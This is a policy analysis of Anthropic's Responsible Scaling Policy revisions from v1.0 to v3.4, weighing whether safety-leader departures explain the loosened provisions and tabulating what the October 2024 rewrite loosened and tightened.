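# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy revisions and the stability of its safety leadership

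## What is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and why would departures matter to it?

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. It sets out which safeguards Anthropic needs before it trains or releases more dangerous models. The first version took effect in September 2023, and Anthropic has revised it eight times since. Some revisions loosened the policy. One explanation for such changes at AI companies is that the people who led safety work left, and nobody of the same standing remained to object. Anthropic is a useful case for testing this explanation because observers generally think its safety leaders stayed, and because safety researchers from its rival OpenAI joined it.

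The policy covers only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company modelled the scheme loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. It also drew on a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, were developing at the time.

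Anthropic (2026) still called the policy a voluntary framework when it announced the third version, but the policy has influenced more than Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### From a test to a safeguard

Until Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, the policy was a set of conditional promises. Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities and compare the result with a level fixed in advance. If the model reached that level, for example because it could help a novice make a biological weapon, Anthropic would either apply stronger safeguards or stop.

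The level fixed in advance is a capability threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reaches the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. To judge whether the help is significant, Anthropic compares what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. The company acknowledges in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice.

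Because full testing is slow, Anthropic runs a preliminary check first. It moves to a comprehensive assessment when a model is notably more capable than the last one that went through it, which means either a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (a measure that converts better methods into an equivalent amount of extra computing power) or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. Staff then map the ways an attacker could use the model, run tests, and try to draw dangerous knowledge out of it. They use versions that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests, since an attacker might trick the model into complying or steal it and remove that training.

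The result is rarely a clear yes or no. Anthropic (2023) described an intermediate case in which a model can provide information about biological weapons that a search engine could not, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. Under version 2.2, Anthropic must treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it can show that the model is sufficiently far below it.

A model that crosses a capability threshold must move to a higher AI Safety Level (ASL), a numbered set of safeguards. If it could help a novice make a biological weapon, the level is ASL-3, which has a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard addresses the risk that a novice might ask the model for help. It calls for several layers of defence against misuse, attacks by testers who try to break them, and continued monitoring. The ASL-3 Security Standard addresses the risk that someone might steal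 the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and run a copy without those defences. It protects the weights against most attackers, though not against states that target the company.

If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic may use temporary measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking the model's answers in one field or substituting a weaker model there. If those are also inadequate, version 2.2 requires Anthropic to withdraw the model from use or, if the problem is security, delete the weights. Anthropic would also pause training any model of comparable or greater ability until the security standard was in place. Version 2.2 says such restrictions "should rarely be necessary". In 2023, Anthropic had promised more bluntly to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures. The 2026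 rewrite changed this last step but kept a threshold for novices and biological weapons.

Under version 2.2 of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who carries out the policy, jointly decide whether a model is far enough below a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management, before a release. The officer also decides what ambiguous wording in the policy means. A change of personnel could therefore weaken the policy in practice without changing its text, and comparing published versions would not reveal this.

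### Who can change the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text and record the differences in a changelog. Version 2.2 contains these rules, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the same division of roles. The one difference is that Anthropic previously had to publish the new text before a change took effect, and may now publish it the same day.

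The 2023 policy already required the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust, but it did not assign anyone to propose them. Read literally, the later wording requires both the chief executive and the officer to support a proposal, so an officer who disagrees can stop a change before the board votes. The Trust has less power over the text, because the board must consult it but need not follow its advice. The Trust has more influence over the company through its power to appoint directors.

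The heads of the alignment, safeguards and security teams have no formal part in amendments, but they can comment on the reports that go to the chief executive and the officer, warn that a requirement is too weak, and take a disagreement outside the company. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. A safety leader who leaves therefore loses influence inside the company but can still raise concerns in public, so a departure may not always make the policy easier to loosen.

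Anthropic foresaw from the start that it might loosen the policy. Two provisions describe when it could do so, and neither concerns who works at the company. The first version allowed a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe, but required Anthropic to consult governments first. Under a footnote to the amendment rule in version 2.2, Anthropic might also lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning is that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

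### The departure explanation

The departure explanation is the claim that companies loosen their safety policies because their safety leaders have left. On this account, a respected safety leader would object to a proposal to drop or soften a duty, and colleagues would have to answer the objection or give way. Once that leader has gone, the proposal passes more easily. People may also propose changes that they would not have thought worth arguing over before.

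At Anthropic, the mechanism would work most directly if an officer who refused to propose a change left and a more accommodating one took over. It could also work indirectly if the head of security left and the officer then redrafted a security requirement without hearing from the person best placed to explain what the new wording gives up. One can check the record for a departure that precedes the change and, in the second case, for a loosened requirement in the field of the person who left.

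This statement of the claim is a reconstruction and should not be attributed to any particular author. In its strongest form, the claim would be that a company loosens its policy only after safety leaders have left. It is unclear whether anyone seriously defends that version, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a critic's position.

Former employees who have spoken publicly emphasize competition between companies instead. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build advanced models. He argued that continuing the race would make it much harder to make a watertight case that a company's work was safe, and he wanted an agreement between companies, with outside auditing. Joe Benton,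 who had worked in a safety team at Anthropic, made a similar argument the same month. He wrote that many safety researchers feel their firms are trapped, because stopping makes way for less scrupulous firms while continuing may mean taking part in enormous harm. The Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV relays his post in *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* and adds that he left to hold AI companies to account.

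*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a 2026 blog post by the outside critic Tech Trenches, also attributes the end of the original promise to pause to competition, saying the race had made that promise a liability.

Coxon and Benton are explaining their own decisions, so their testimony cannot establish why Anthropic amended a particular clause. But it gives one reason to doubt the departure explanation, because they describe resignation as a response to the pressure of the race. If that is right, a company could have both departures and looser policies without the departures having caused the loosening.

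### Why a company with few exits is a test

A single clear case of Anthropic loosening its policy while its safety leaders were still in their posts would show that the policy can loosen without departures. It would not show that departures are harmless, or that they played no part at another company, since a policy can weaken for more than one reason.

Anthropic's case is clearer than most because the later wording of its amendment rule makes the officer one of the two people who propose changes. Any loosening under that wording therefore has the consent of the person whose job is to guard the policy. The departure explanation assumes that safety leaders resist such changes. An officer who stays and proposes a loosening is evidence against that assumption, largely regardless of whether the officer acted from conviction or under pressure.

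The check works only if the definitions of its terms stay fixed. Otherwise, anyone could make the explanation appear to hold by counting every researcher who ever resigned as a lost safety leader, or appear to fail by counting almost nobody.

A loosening is a change that drops, delays or narrows a duty, or replaces a fixed test with the company's judgement. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic lengthened the interval for one kind of testing from three months to six. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed work and that the longer one would allow better tests. That may well be true, but the change counts as a loosening whatever its outcome, because the company owed a test less often. A tightening adds a duty, widens one, or gives someone outside management a new check. In April 2026, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to approve Anthropic's choice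 of outside reviewers. One version can contain both kinds of change, so each change needs to be judged separately.

In this report, a safety leader is the Responsible Scaling Officer, a co-founder with a safety remit, or the head of an alignment, safeguards, policy-implementation or security team. Other members of those teams do not count. An exit is a safety leader's departure from the company, so a handover of the officer's post between two people who both stay is not an exit. Coxon was a researcher, and his resignation counts only if he also led one of these teams. Benton is a closer case because he worked in a safety team, but his departure would count only if he headed it. Both men went public after the latest version in the table below had taken effect, so neither case bears on the changes up to that point.

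### The versions and their dates

Any argument about what came first depends on dates. Anthropic's own list gives the following.

| Version | Took effect | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| v1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – |
| v2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 |
| v2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 |
| v2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 |
| v3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 |
| v3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 |
| v3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 |
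| v3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 |
| v3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 |

Drafting, consultation and the board's approval all come before a new version of the policy takes effect, so a resignation a few days before that date is weak evidence that the person's absence let the change through.

On 13 November 2026 the list still ended with v3.4, but a further revision was under discussion. Anthropic was considering an update to keep humans in control of the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the company's filing for a share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic filed an amendment stating that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, a judgement based on the models it expects to build and its overall pace.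 Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Amodei (2026) described new voluntary safety steps that the company hoped to "formalize over time".

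## How stable was Anthropic's safety leadership, and who arrived from OpenAI?

No publicly named safety leader left Anthropic between September 2023 and the end of 2025, so in that narrow sense its safety leadership was as stable as is usually assumed. But new people took over as Responsible Scaling Officer and security chief, two of the five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust left, and one of the best-known arrivals from OpenAI stayed for about six months. Anthropic also did not name the heads of some safety teams when it listed the teams, so a departure there could have gone unnoticed.

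The roster below comes mainly from Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), which lists the leadership as of November 2025.

| Post | Who held it, September 2023 to December 2025 | Known exit from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Sam McCandlish until 15 October 2024, then Jared Kaplan | None; McCandlish stayed in other posts |
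| Head of alignment science | Jan Leike, who led a new alignment team from May 2024 and all of alignment science by November 2025 | None |
| Chief information security officer | Jason Clinton from April 2023, Vitaly Gudanets from September 2025 | None; Clinton stayed as deputy |
| Head of Responsible Scaling | Anthropic opened the post in October 2024; the holder is unclear | Unclear |
| Heads of Trust & Safety and of the RSP Team | Anthropic did not name them in October 2024 | Unclear |
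| Long-Term Benefit Trust (outside management) | Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson throughout; Jason Matheny until December 2023; Paul Christiano until April 2024; Richard Fontaine by November 2025 | Matheny and Christiano left the Trust |

The two rows marked "unclear" are gaps in the record. Trust & Safety builds the safeguards on released models, and the RSP Team drafts the policy and coordinates the work on it across the company, so the heads of both teams count as safety leaders. No exit from either post is known, but resignations at that level rarely make the news, so one may have gone unreported. These gaps matter little for the direct form of the departure explanation, which depends on the officer, because the record for that post is complete. They matter more for the indirect form, which depends on the heads of teams.

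All seven of Anthropic's co-founders were still at the company in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That means no co-founder with a safety remit had left, however broadly the term is defined. It plausibly covers Chris Olah, who tries to reverse-engineer neural networks so that people can understand them, but probably not Tom Brown, who runs the computing infrastructure. When Anthropic filed for its share sale, Kaplan was still chief science officer, and Jack Clark had moved from head of policy to head of public benefit, as Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* sets out.

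### The officer's handover in October 2024

Anthropic announced a change of Responsible Scaling Officer in the same post that introduced v2.0 of the policy, on 15 October 2024. Kaplan would replace McCandlish, who had held the role for the previous year. Both men are co-founders, and McCandlish was chief technology officer at the time.

The company gave no explicit reason for the change. It credited McCandlish with overseeing the policy's initial implementation and said he would continue to focus on his duties as chief technology officer. This suggests, but does not establish, that the two jobs had become too much for one person. Silicon Republic's *Anthropic updates policy to address AI risks* (2024) reported the change the next day without further explanation. If McCandlish had objected to v2.0, the company's announcement probably would not have mentioned it.

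McCandlish stayed at Anthropic in senior roles, which makes a serious quarrel less likely. He remained chief technology officer for another year. In October 2025 Rahul Patil, from the payments company Stripe, took over that post, and McCandlish became chief architect, working on model training and large-scale systems and reporting to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. He was a senior colleague of the people who ran the policy for the whole period and could have continued arguing with them about it, though it is unknown whether he did.

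The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the officer's departure led to the rewrite, because the new text and the new officer arrived together. Most of the drafting must have taken place while McCandlish held the post, although Kaplan may well have worked on it before he took over. Anthropic also didn't need to replace McCandlish to get the rewrite past him, since the 2023 policy gave the officer no formal role in proposing amendments.

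There is no evidence that McCandlish was stricter than Kaplan. If he was, the handover could still support the explanation, because Anthropic would have found it easier to loosen the policy in v2.1 and v2.2, when Kaplan was the officer.

A better objection is that neither officer was independent of model development. McCandlish led the technical organisation, and Kaplan, according to Observer, oversees the development of Anthropic's foundation models with other senior technical staff. A pause in training would have held up their own work. Kaplan does have a record in safety research, having helped develop constitutional AI, a method of training models to follow a written set of principles. But the departure explanation depends on the idea that the safety leader restrains the company, and an officer who also helps lead model development may be a weak restraint however long he stays.

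In the same post, Anthropic advertised a new position, Head of Responsible Scaling, to coordinate the many teams that must comply with the policy. The company had some reason to create the role, since it had found small lapses in its first review of its own compliance, including a set of evaluations that staff completed three days late, and had concluded that it needed to track compliance better. It is unclear who took the job. If someone did and then left the company before the end of 2025, that would count as a safety leadership exit, because the role leads policy implementation.

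Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also joined Anthropic to work on the policy. His formal rank is uncertain, and he may not have headed a team. Both he and whoever became Head of Responsible Scaling were additions to the staff. Anthropic was adding people to administer the policy during the years it was revising the text.

### Who came from OpenAI

Former OpenAI staff had run Anthropic from the start. Dario Amodei had been a vice president of research at OpenAI, Daniela Amodei vice president of safety and policy, and Clark policy director. According to Observer, Dario Amodei and six colleagues left because they disagreed with OpenAI about AI safety. They left about three years before the researchers who moved to Anthropic in 2024. McCandlish was one of the six, and Kaplan had been a research consultant at OpenAI, so both Responsible Scaling Officers came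 from there too.

The clearest case is Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever. The team worked on keeping AI systems under control even if they become far more capable than people. Leike resigned in May 2024, after Sutskever did, and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. On 28 May Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic, as Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024) reported.

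In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), Leike wrote that he wanted to "continue the superalignment mission" at Anthropic. He said his new team would work on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to check unaided. It would also work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor and researchers test whether it picks up the intended behaviour, and try to automate alignment research. Data Phoenix's *Jan Leike joined Anthropic as an alignment team lead* adds that he would report to Kaplan and that Anthropic's existing researchers on scalable oversight would report to him.

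By November 2025 Leike led all of alignment science, still under Kaplan. He may have shared the role, because 王's *人才反向流動8倍差距！Anthropic憑什麼讓OpenAI工程師投靠？* relays a Business Insider article that describes him as co-leading the alignment team.

The evidence that Leike had a say in the policy is indirect. From October 2024 he reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who propose amendments. The policy also depends partly on work in his field. Anthropic described Alignment Science as including groups that developed safety measures for ASL-3 and above, tested models for abilities relevant to misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), and ran the company's internal stress-testing. It is unclear whether Leike supported or opposed any particular amendment.

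Leike's presence still matters because he was one of the people in the industry most likely to object if Anthropic loosened its policy. He had shown that he would resign over safety and publicly criticise his employer when he left. He was at Anthropic when v2.0, v2.1 and v2.2 took effect, and he stayed even though the company had loosened parts of the policy. Perhaps he thought the changes were acceptable, or perhaps he disliked some of them but judged that he could do more good inside the company.

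Durk Kingma, another OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic, according to 王. He came as an AI researcher after several years at Google DeepMind, and there is no sign that he led a safety team or worked on the policy. Some hires with safety motives came from DeepMind rather than OpenAI. One of them, the researcher Nicholas Carlini, wrote that people at Anthropic really cared about the safety issues he cared about.

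### John Schulman's arrival and departure

Schulman is the hardest person to classify because he came to work on alignment and left within the period. He co-founded OpenAI and was a leading figure in creating ChatGPT. He had helped lead OpenAI's post-training team, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and had headed alignment science, according to CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To ‘Gain New Perspectives’*.

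In a note to colleagues, quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (6 August 2024), Schulman said he was moving because he wanted to concentrate more on AI alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He also denied that he was leaving for lack of support, so his case differs from Leike's, and he should not be counted as a safety researcher whom OpenAI drove out.

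Anthropic confirmed late on Wednesday 5 February 2025 that John Schulman had left, according to Reuters' *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025). Kaplan said in a statement that the company was sad to see him go and supported his decision to pursue new opportunities. A day later, Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, citing two sources, that he was joining the new company of Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She put his stay at five months, though six had passed since he announced his move to Anthropic. His reason for leaving was unclear at first. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's brief stint at Anthropic comes to an end* reported in an update that he later praised Anthropic's "stimulating research environment" and said he had left for an attractive alternative.

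Schulman was not a safety leader at Anthropic under the definition used here. He was neither the Responsible Scaling Officer nor an Anthropic co-founder, and the reports on his arrival and departure do not describe him as running a team. He had been head of alignment science at OpenAI, but his wish for hands-on work suggests that he was moving away from management. Leike, who led an alignment team at Anthropic, stayed at the company.

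There is a decent case for counting Schulman as part of the safety leadership, because the departure explanation depends on standing among colleagues, and a co-founder of OpenAI has that whatever his title. If he counts, Anthropic had one exit, 54 days before v2.1 took effect and 98 days before v2.2. Those gaps are short enough that his absence could have overlapped with the drafting.

Even then, his departure could explain only part of the record. He was on the staff in October 2024, when v2.0 lengthened the testing interval, so that loosening happened without his departure. His departure could help explain v2.1 or v2.2 only if Anthropic had loosened something he was likely to defend, most obviously a duty concerning alignment. He did not complain about the policy in his own account of leaving.

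### The security chiefs

The policy sets separate standards for protecting model weights, so a change of security chief should be easier to connect with a change in the text than most leadership changes. Jason Clinton joined from Google in April 2023 as Anthropic's first chief information security officer. His speaker's biography, Databricks' *Jason Clinton*, mentions his part in promoting the security organisation's work to uphold the policy. He led security when each version from v1.0 to v2.2 took effect.

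Vitaly Gudanets succeeded Clinton as chief information security officer in September 2025, and Clinton stayed on as his deputy. Gudanets had held the same job at Netflix for nearly four years, after more than a decade at Google, according to Hill's *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*. Anthropic was expanding its security teams at the time, which is the most natural explanation for hiring someone who had run security at a larger company. The Stack reported that an outside researcher had found security flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, earlier that year, but did not say that they led to the appointment.

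The security chief's reporting line changed soon afterwards, when Patil became chief technology officer in October and took charge of an engineering organisation that includes security. Within about a month, both the security chief and the executive above him were newcomers.

Both changes came after v2.2 took effect in May 2025 and before v3.0 in February 2026, so neither can explain a revision from 2024 or 2025. By the time of v3.0, Gudanets had been in the post for about five months. If Clinton was still his deputy, the person who knew the old security commitments best was still at Anthropic.

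### Trustees and directors

Turnover was higher among the trustees, who oversee Anthropic from outside its management. They are not safety leaders under the definition, but they advise on amendments to the policy, so their departures have some bearing on it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* introduced the five initial trustees, whom the board had chosen after a year-long search. They served one-year terms and had no financial interest in the company.

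Two of them soon left. Jason Matheny, chief executive of the policy research organisation RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Anthropic's explanations for both departures.

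Of all the departures in the period, Christiano's best fits the departure explanation. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, whereas the remaining trustees ran a global health organisation, an evidence-based charity and a group of philanthropic projects. So the Trust lost its AI safety specialist about six months before Anthropic replaced the policy his ideas had helped shape.

Christiano's departure from the Trust modestly supports the explanation, but less than its timing suggests. He could have advised against v2.0 but not blocked it, and he left for a public job in the same field with no known complaint about Anthropic. Still, a trustee who understands the tests can ask questions that others would not think of, and Christiano was no longer on the Trust when Anthropic adopted the looser terms in v2.0.

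Anthropic wrote that the trustees would elect replacements in due course, but they were slow to do so. Observer's November 2025 list has four trustees, and the only new one is Richard Fontaine, chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Unless somebody else joined and left in between, the Trust had at least one empty seat at each of the three revisions. The remaining trustees select new members in consultation with Anthropic, as the company explained when Fontaine joined.

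Fontaine brought back some of the national security expertise the Trust lost when Matheny left. None of the trustees listed in November 2025 was a technical safety researcher like Christiano. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, was joining the Trust. Later that year Anthropic hired him as its chief global affairs officer, moving him from oversight into management.

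The board of directors, which votes on amendments while the trustees do not, also changed. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* reports that Luke Muehlhauser stepped down to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research among other causes, and that the Trust chose Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent, as a director. In November 2025 the other directors were the two Amodeis, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, and Reed Hastings of Netflix. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that by October 2026 the board also had a safety and risk committee, made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

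### What the retention figures measure

The widely quoted figure that Anthropic keeps 80% of its staff seems to support the premise of stability. It comes from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which took people each company had hired at least two years earlier and calculated what share were still there at the end of their second year. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

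TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the hiring window as 2021 to early 2023. Anthropic therefore hired everyone in the sample before it had a Responsible Scaling Policy, and the figure excludes everyone who arrived from 2024 on, including Leike and Schulman.

SignalFire used self-reported data from public LinkedIn profiles, which it warns may contain errors or incomplete dates. TechRepublic reported that two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, had left Anthropic for Meta but had not updated their public profiles. Outdated profiles make former employees look like current ones, which inflates retention. This probably happens at every company, so the ranking is somewhat more trustworthy than the percentages, although the gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is only two points.

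SignalFire also has interests of its own, since it invests in AI companies and promotes the database behind the report as an advantage for the firms in its portfolio. Anthropic is not among the notable investments it lists, but the finding has been useful publicity for SignalFire, which in January 2026 published advice for start-ups under a headline about Anthropic's 80% retention rate. The next edition of the report, by SignalFire (2026), gives no retention figure for individual AI companies, so it does not show whether the rate stayed at that level.

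SignalFire produced two other popular statistics in its 2025 report. It stated that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and it put the ratio for DeepMind at nearly eleven to one. It did not say whether it had adjusted for company size. If it only counted moves in each direction, the ratios would partly reflect that larger companies have more people who can leave. SignalFire conceded that some of the flow was to be expected because Anthropic was the fashionable new start-up.

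Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* relays an August 2025 report that Anthropic was hiring engineers 2.68 times as fast as it was losing them, against 2.18 for OpenAI. This ratio reflects growth more than loyalty. A company that hires 268 engineers while losing 100 has about the same ratio as one that hires 27 while losing 10. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that small headcounts and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to assess.

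Even a perfect staff-wide retention figure would be of little use for judging the stability of safety leadership, because the group is so small. Four people in the roster, McCandlish, Kaplan, Leike and Clinton, had joined by mid-2024. If each had an 80% chance of staying for two years, independently of the others, the chance that all four would stay is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At OpenAI's rate of 67%, it would be about 20%. Two years without a departure from a group this small is therefore not very surprising, even without any special loyalty.

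The calculation is rough and probably understates how likely these four people were to stay. Two of them are co-founders, who have reasons to stay that are unrelated to the safety policy. Kaplan, for example, held about 242 million shares when Anthropic filed for its share sale. Dario Amodei says employees refused large offers from Meta because of "alignment with the mission." Both money and mission may have kept people at Anthropic, but we can't infer from either motive whether those who stayed agreed with the revisions.

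## What did the October 2024 rewrite loosen, and what did it tighten?

The October 2024 rewrite loosened most of the policy's fixed tests and detailed safeguards. It tightened the rules on how Anthropic documents its decisions and who may comment on them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the text of v2.0, ends with a changelog that explains the changes Anthropic considered most notable. A comparison with v1.0 shows a few more, including those in the rows below on cyberattacks, financial preparation for a pause and the officer's compliance reports.

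| Provision | v1.0 | v2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for post-training gains | Every three months | After six months of accumulated gains | Loosening |
| Form of the test | Prespecified evaluations | Reasoned case judged by the chief executive and the officer | Loosening |
| Safety buffer | Sixfold margin in effective compute | Informal forecasts | Loosening |
| Effort to draw out abilities | Post-training worth up to 1% of training cost | Whatever a realistic attacker could do | Loosening |
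| Autonomous replication | Threshold for ASL-3 | Checkpoint for more testing and preparation | Loosening |
| AI research | Tentative sign of ASL-4 | Formal threshold | Tightening |
| Cyberattacks | Part of the ASL-3 misuse threshold | Under investigation, no threshold | Loosening |
| ASL-3 deployment measures | Detailed measures | Outcomes to demonstrate | Loosening |
| ASL-3 security measures | Detailed controls, some defence against states | Outcomes, named attackers, plans for audits | Unclear |
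| Internal and trusted users | Expert attack tests for every form of deployment | Access controls and monitoring | Loosening |
| Distillation attacks at ASL-2 | Monitoring | No requirement | Loosening |
| Preparing for a pause | Plans and finances must support one | Staff must know one is possible | Loosening |
| Officer's compliance reports | To the board and the Trust | To the board | Loosening |
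| Capability and Safeguards Reports | Test results go to the board and the Trust | Written reports reach both before a release | Tightening |
| Critique and outside input | No general duty | Feedback from staff and outside experts, yearly compliance review | Tightening |
| Notice to the US government | None | Required when a model needs more than ASL-2 | Tightening |
| Reports of non-compliance | Procedure due by ASL-3 | Procedure at once, with protection for staff | Tightening |
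| Non-disparagement clauses | No provision | Limits on their use | Tightening |
| Meaning of "ASL" | Safeguards and models | Safeguards only | Unclear |

The count of eleven loosenings to six tightenings depends on how one divides the provisions, and some rows matter far more than others. The change in the last row, for example, is mostly in vocabulary. In practice, it lets Anthropic require stronger security without stronger deployment measures, or the reverse.

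### How often Anthropic tests, and who judges the result

Version 1.0 committed Anthropic to evaluating its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also required evaluations every three months, to catch gains made without a new training run, through better prompting, new tools or fine-tuning. Version 2.0 kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

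In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post comparing the two versions, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) thought six months was fine for now but expected it to become uncomfortable once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. He also found the rule loosely worded, because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. If it checked after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, it would start the full assessment late without breaking the rule.

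A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the update, replied in the comments that the policy already meant an assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was surely the intention. He mainly complained that the wording made it hard to tell readers what Anthropic had clearly committed to.

Another commenter pointed out a second difference. Version 1.0 implied that each round of tests had to finish within three months of the last, whereas v2.0 sets when a round should start. Anthropic should then "ideally" finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. Finished rounds could therefore be about seven months apart, more than double the original three.

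The change in the form of the test matters more. Under v1.0, if a test result exceeded a preset threshold and the safeguards for the next safety level were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and analyse the danger. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it had to design new tests and amend the policy, with the board's approval, before resuming training.

Under v2.0, staff choose the tests and write a Capability Report arguing that the model is far enough below each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument succeeds. Anthropic said it made the change because predefined tests may miss new risks or trigger far below the level that matters, and because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

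The new method is stricter in one respect. Under v1.0, training continued unless a test result triggered a stop, whereas v2.0 requires Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous if staff can't make the case that it is safe. The chief executive can't approve a model until staff have compiled the evidence. The old text was also less exact than it looks, because it gave a numerical pass mark for autonomous abilities but its tests for biological weapons were still in development.

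The change still loosened the policy. The board or an outsider could have compared a model's score with a number, and might have noticed if Anthropic ignored it. They can't check an argument that a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold in the same way, and the two people who judge that argument also run the company and its model development.

### The sixfold buffer and the 1% rule

A model tested at intervals could become dangerous between tests. Version 1.0 addressed this risk by designing the tests to trigger early, at abilities a model would reach with about a sixth of the effective compute a dangerous model would need.

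Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the test triggers at 100. In the worst case, staff test the model at 99 units and find nothing. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, at 396 units, and triggers while the model is still below 600. Training could continue during the tests as long as effective compute grew by less than another factor of about 1.5 (six divided by four).

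Without a buffer, the test would trigger only at 600. A model cleared at 599 units would not be tested again until 2,396, nearly four times the dangerous level. A threefold buffer would also be too small, because the test would trigger at 200 and a model cleared at 199 would reach 796 before the next one. The buffer therefore has to be larger than the testing interval, and Anthropic set it at six to leave some room for the time testing takes.

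The guarantee holds only if staff know where the dangerous level lies and how quickly a model's abilities grow with compute. In October 2024 Anthropic conceded that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence. It therefore gave up a promise that it could not verify it was keeping. But it could have tested more often to allow for the uncertainty, and v1.0 had suggested testing at every doubling of effective compute for more dangerous models.

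Version 2.0 calls for informal forecasts of how a model would score in the next round of tests. If a model is only just below a threshold, the officer may limit further training to less than a fourfold increase. This limit could achieve much the same as the buffer, but it is optional.

Version 1.0 had a 1% rule because a thief or a skilled user might improve a model cheaply after training. A model counted as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1% of its training cost would give it a dangerous ability. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that meant less than $1 million of work. Anthropic replaced the figure with a duty to match the resources of a realistic attacker, including fine-tuning, expert prompting and the software that lets a model use tools. It argued that specific methods go out of date.

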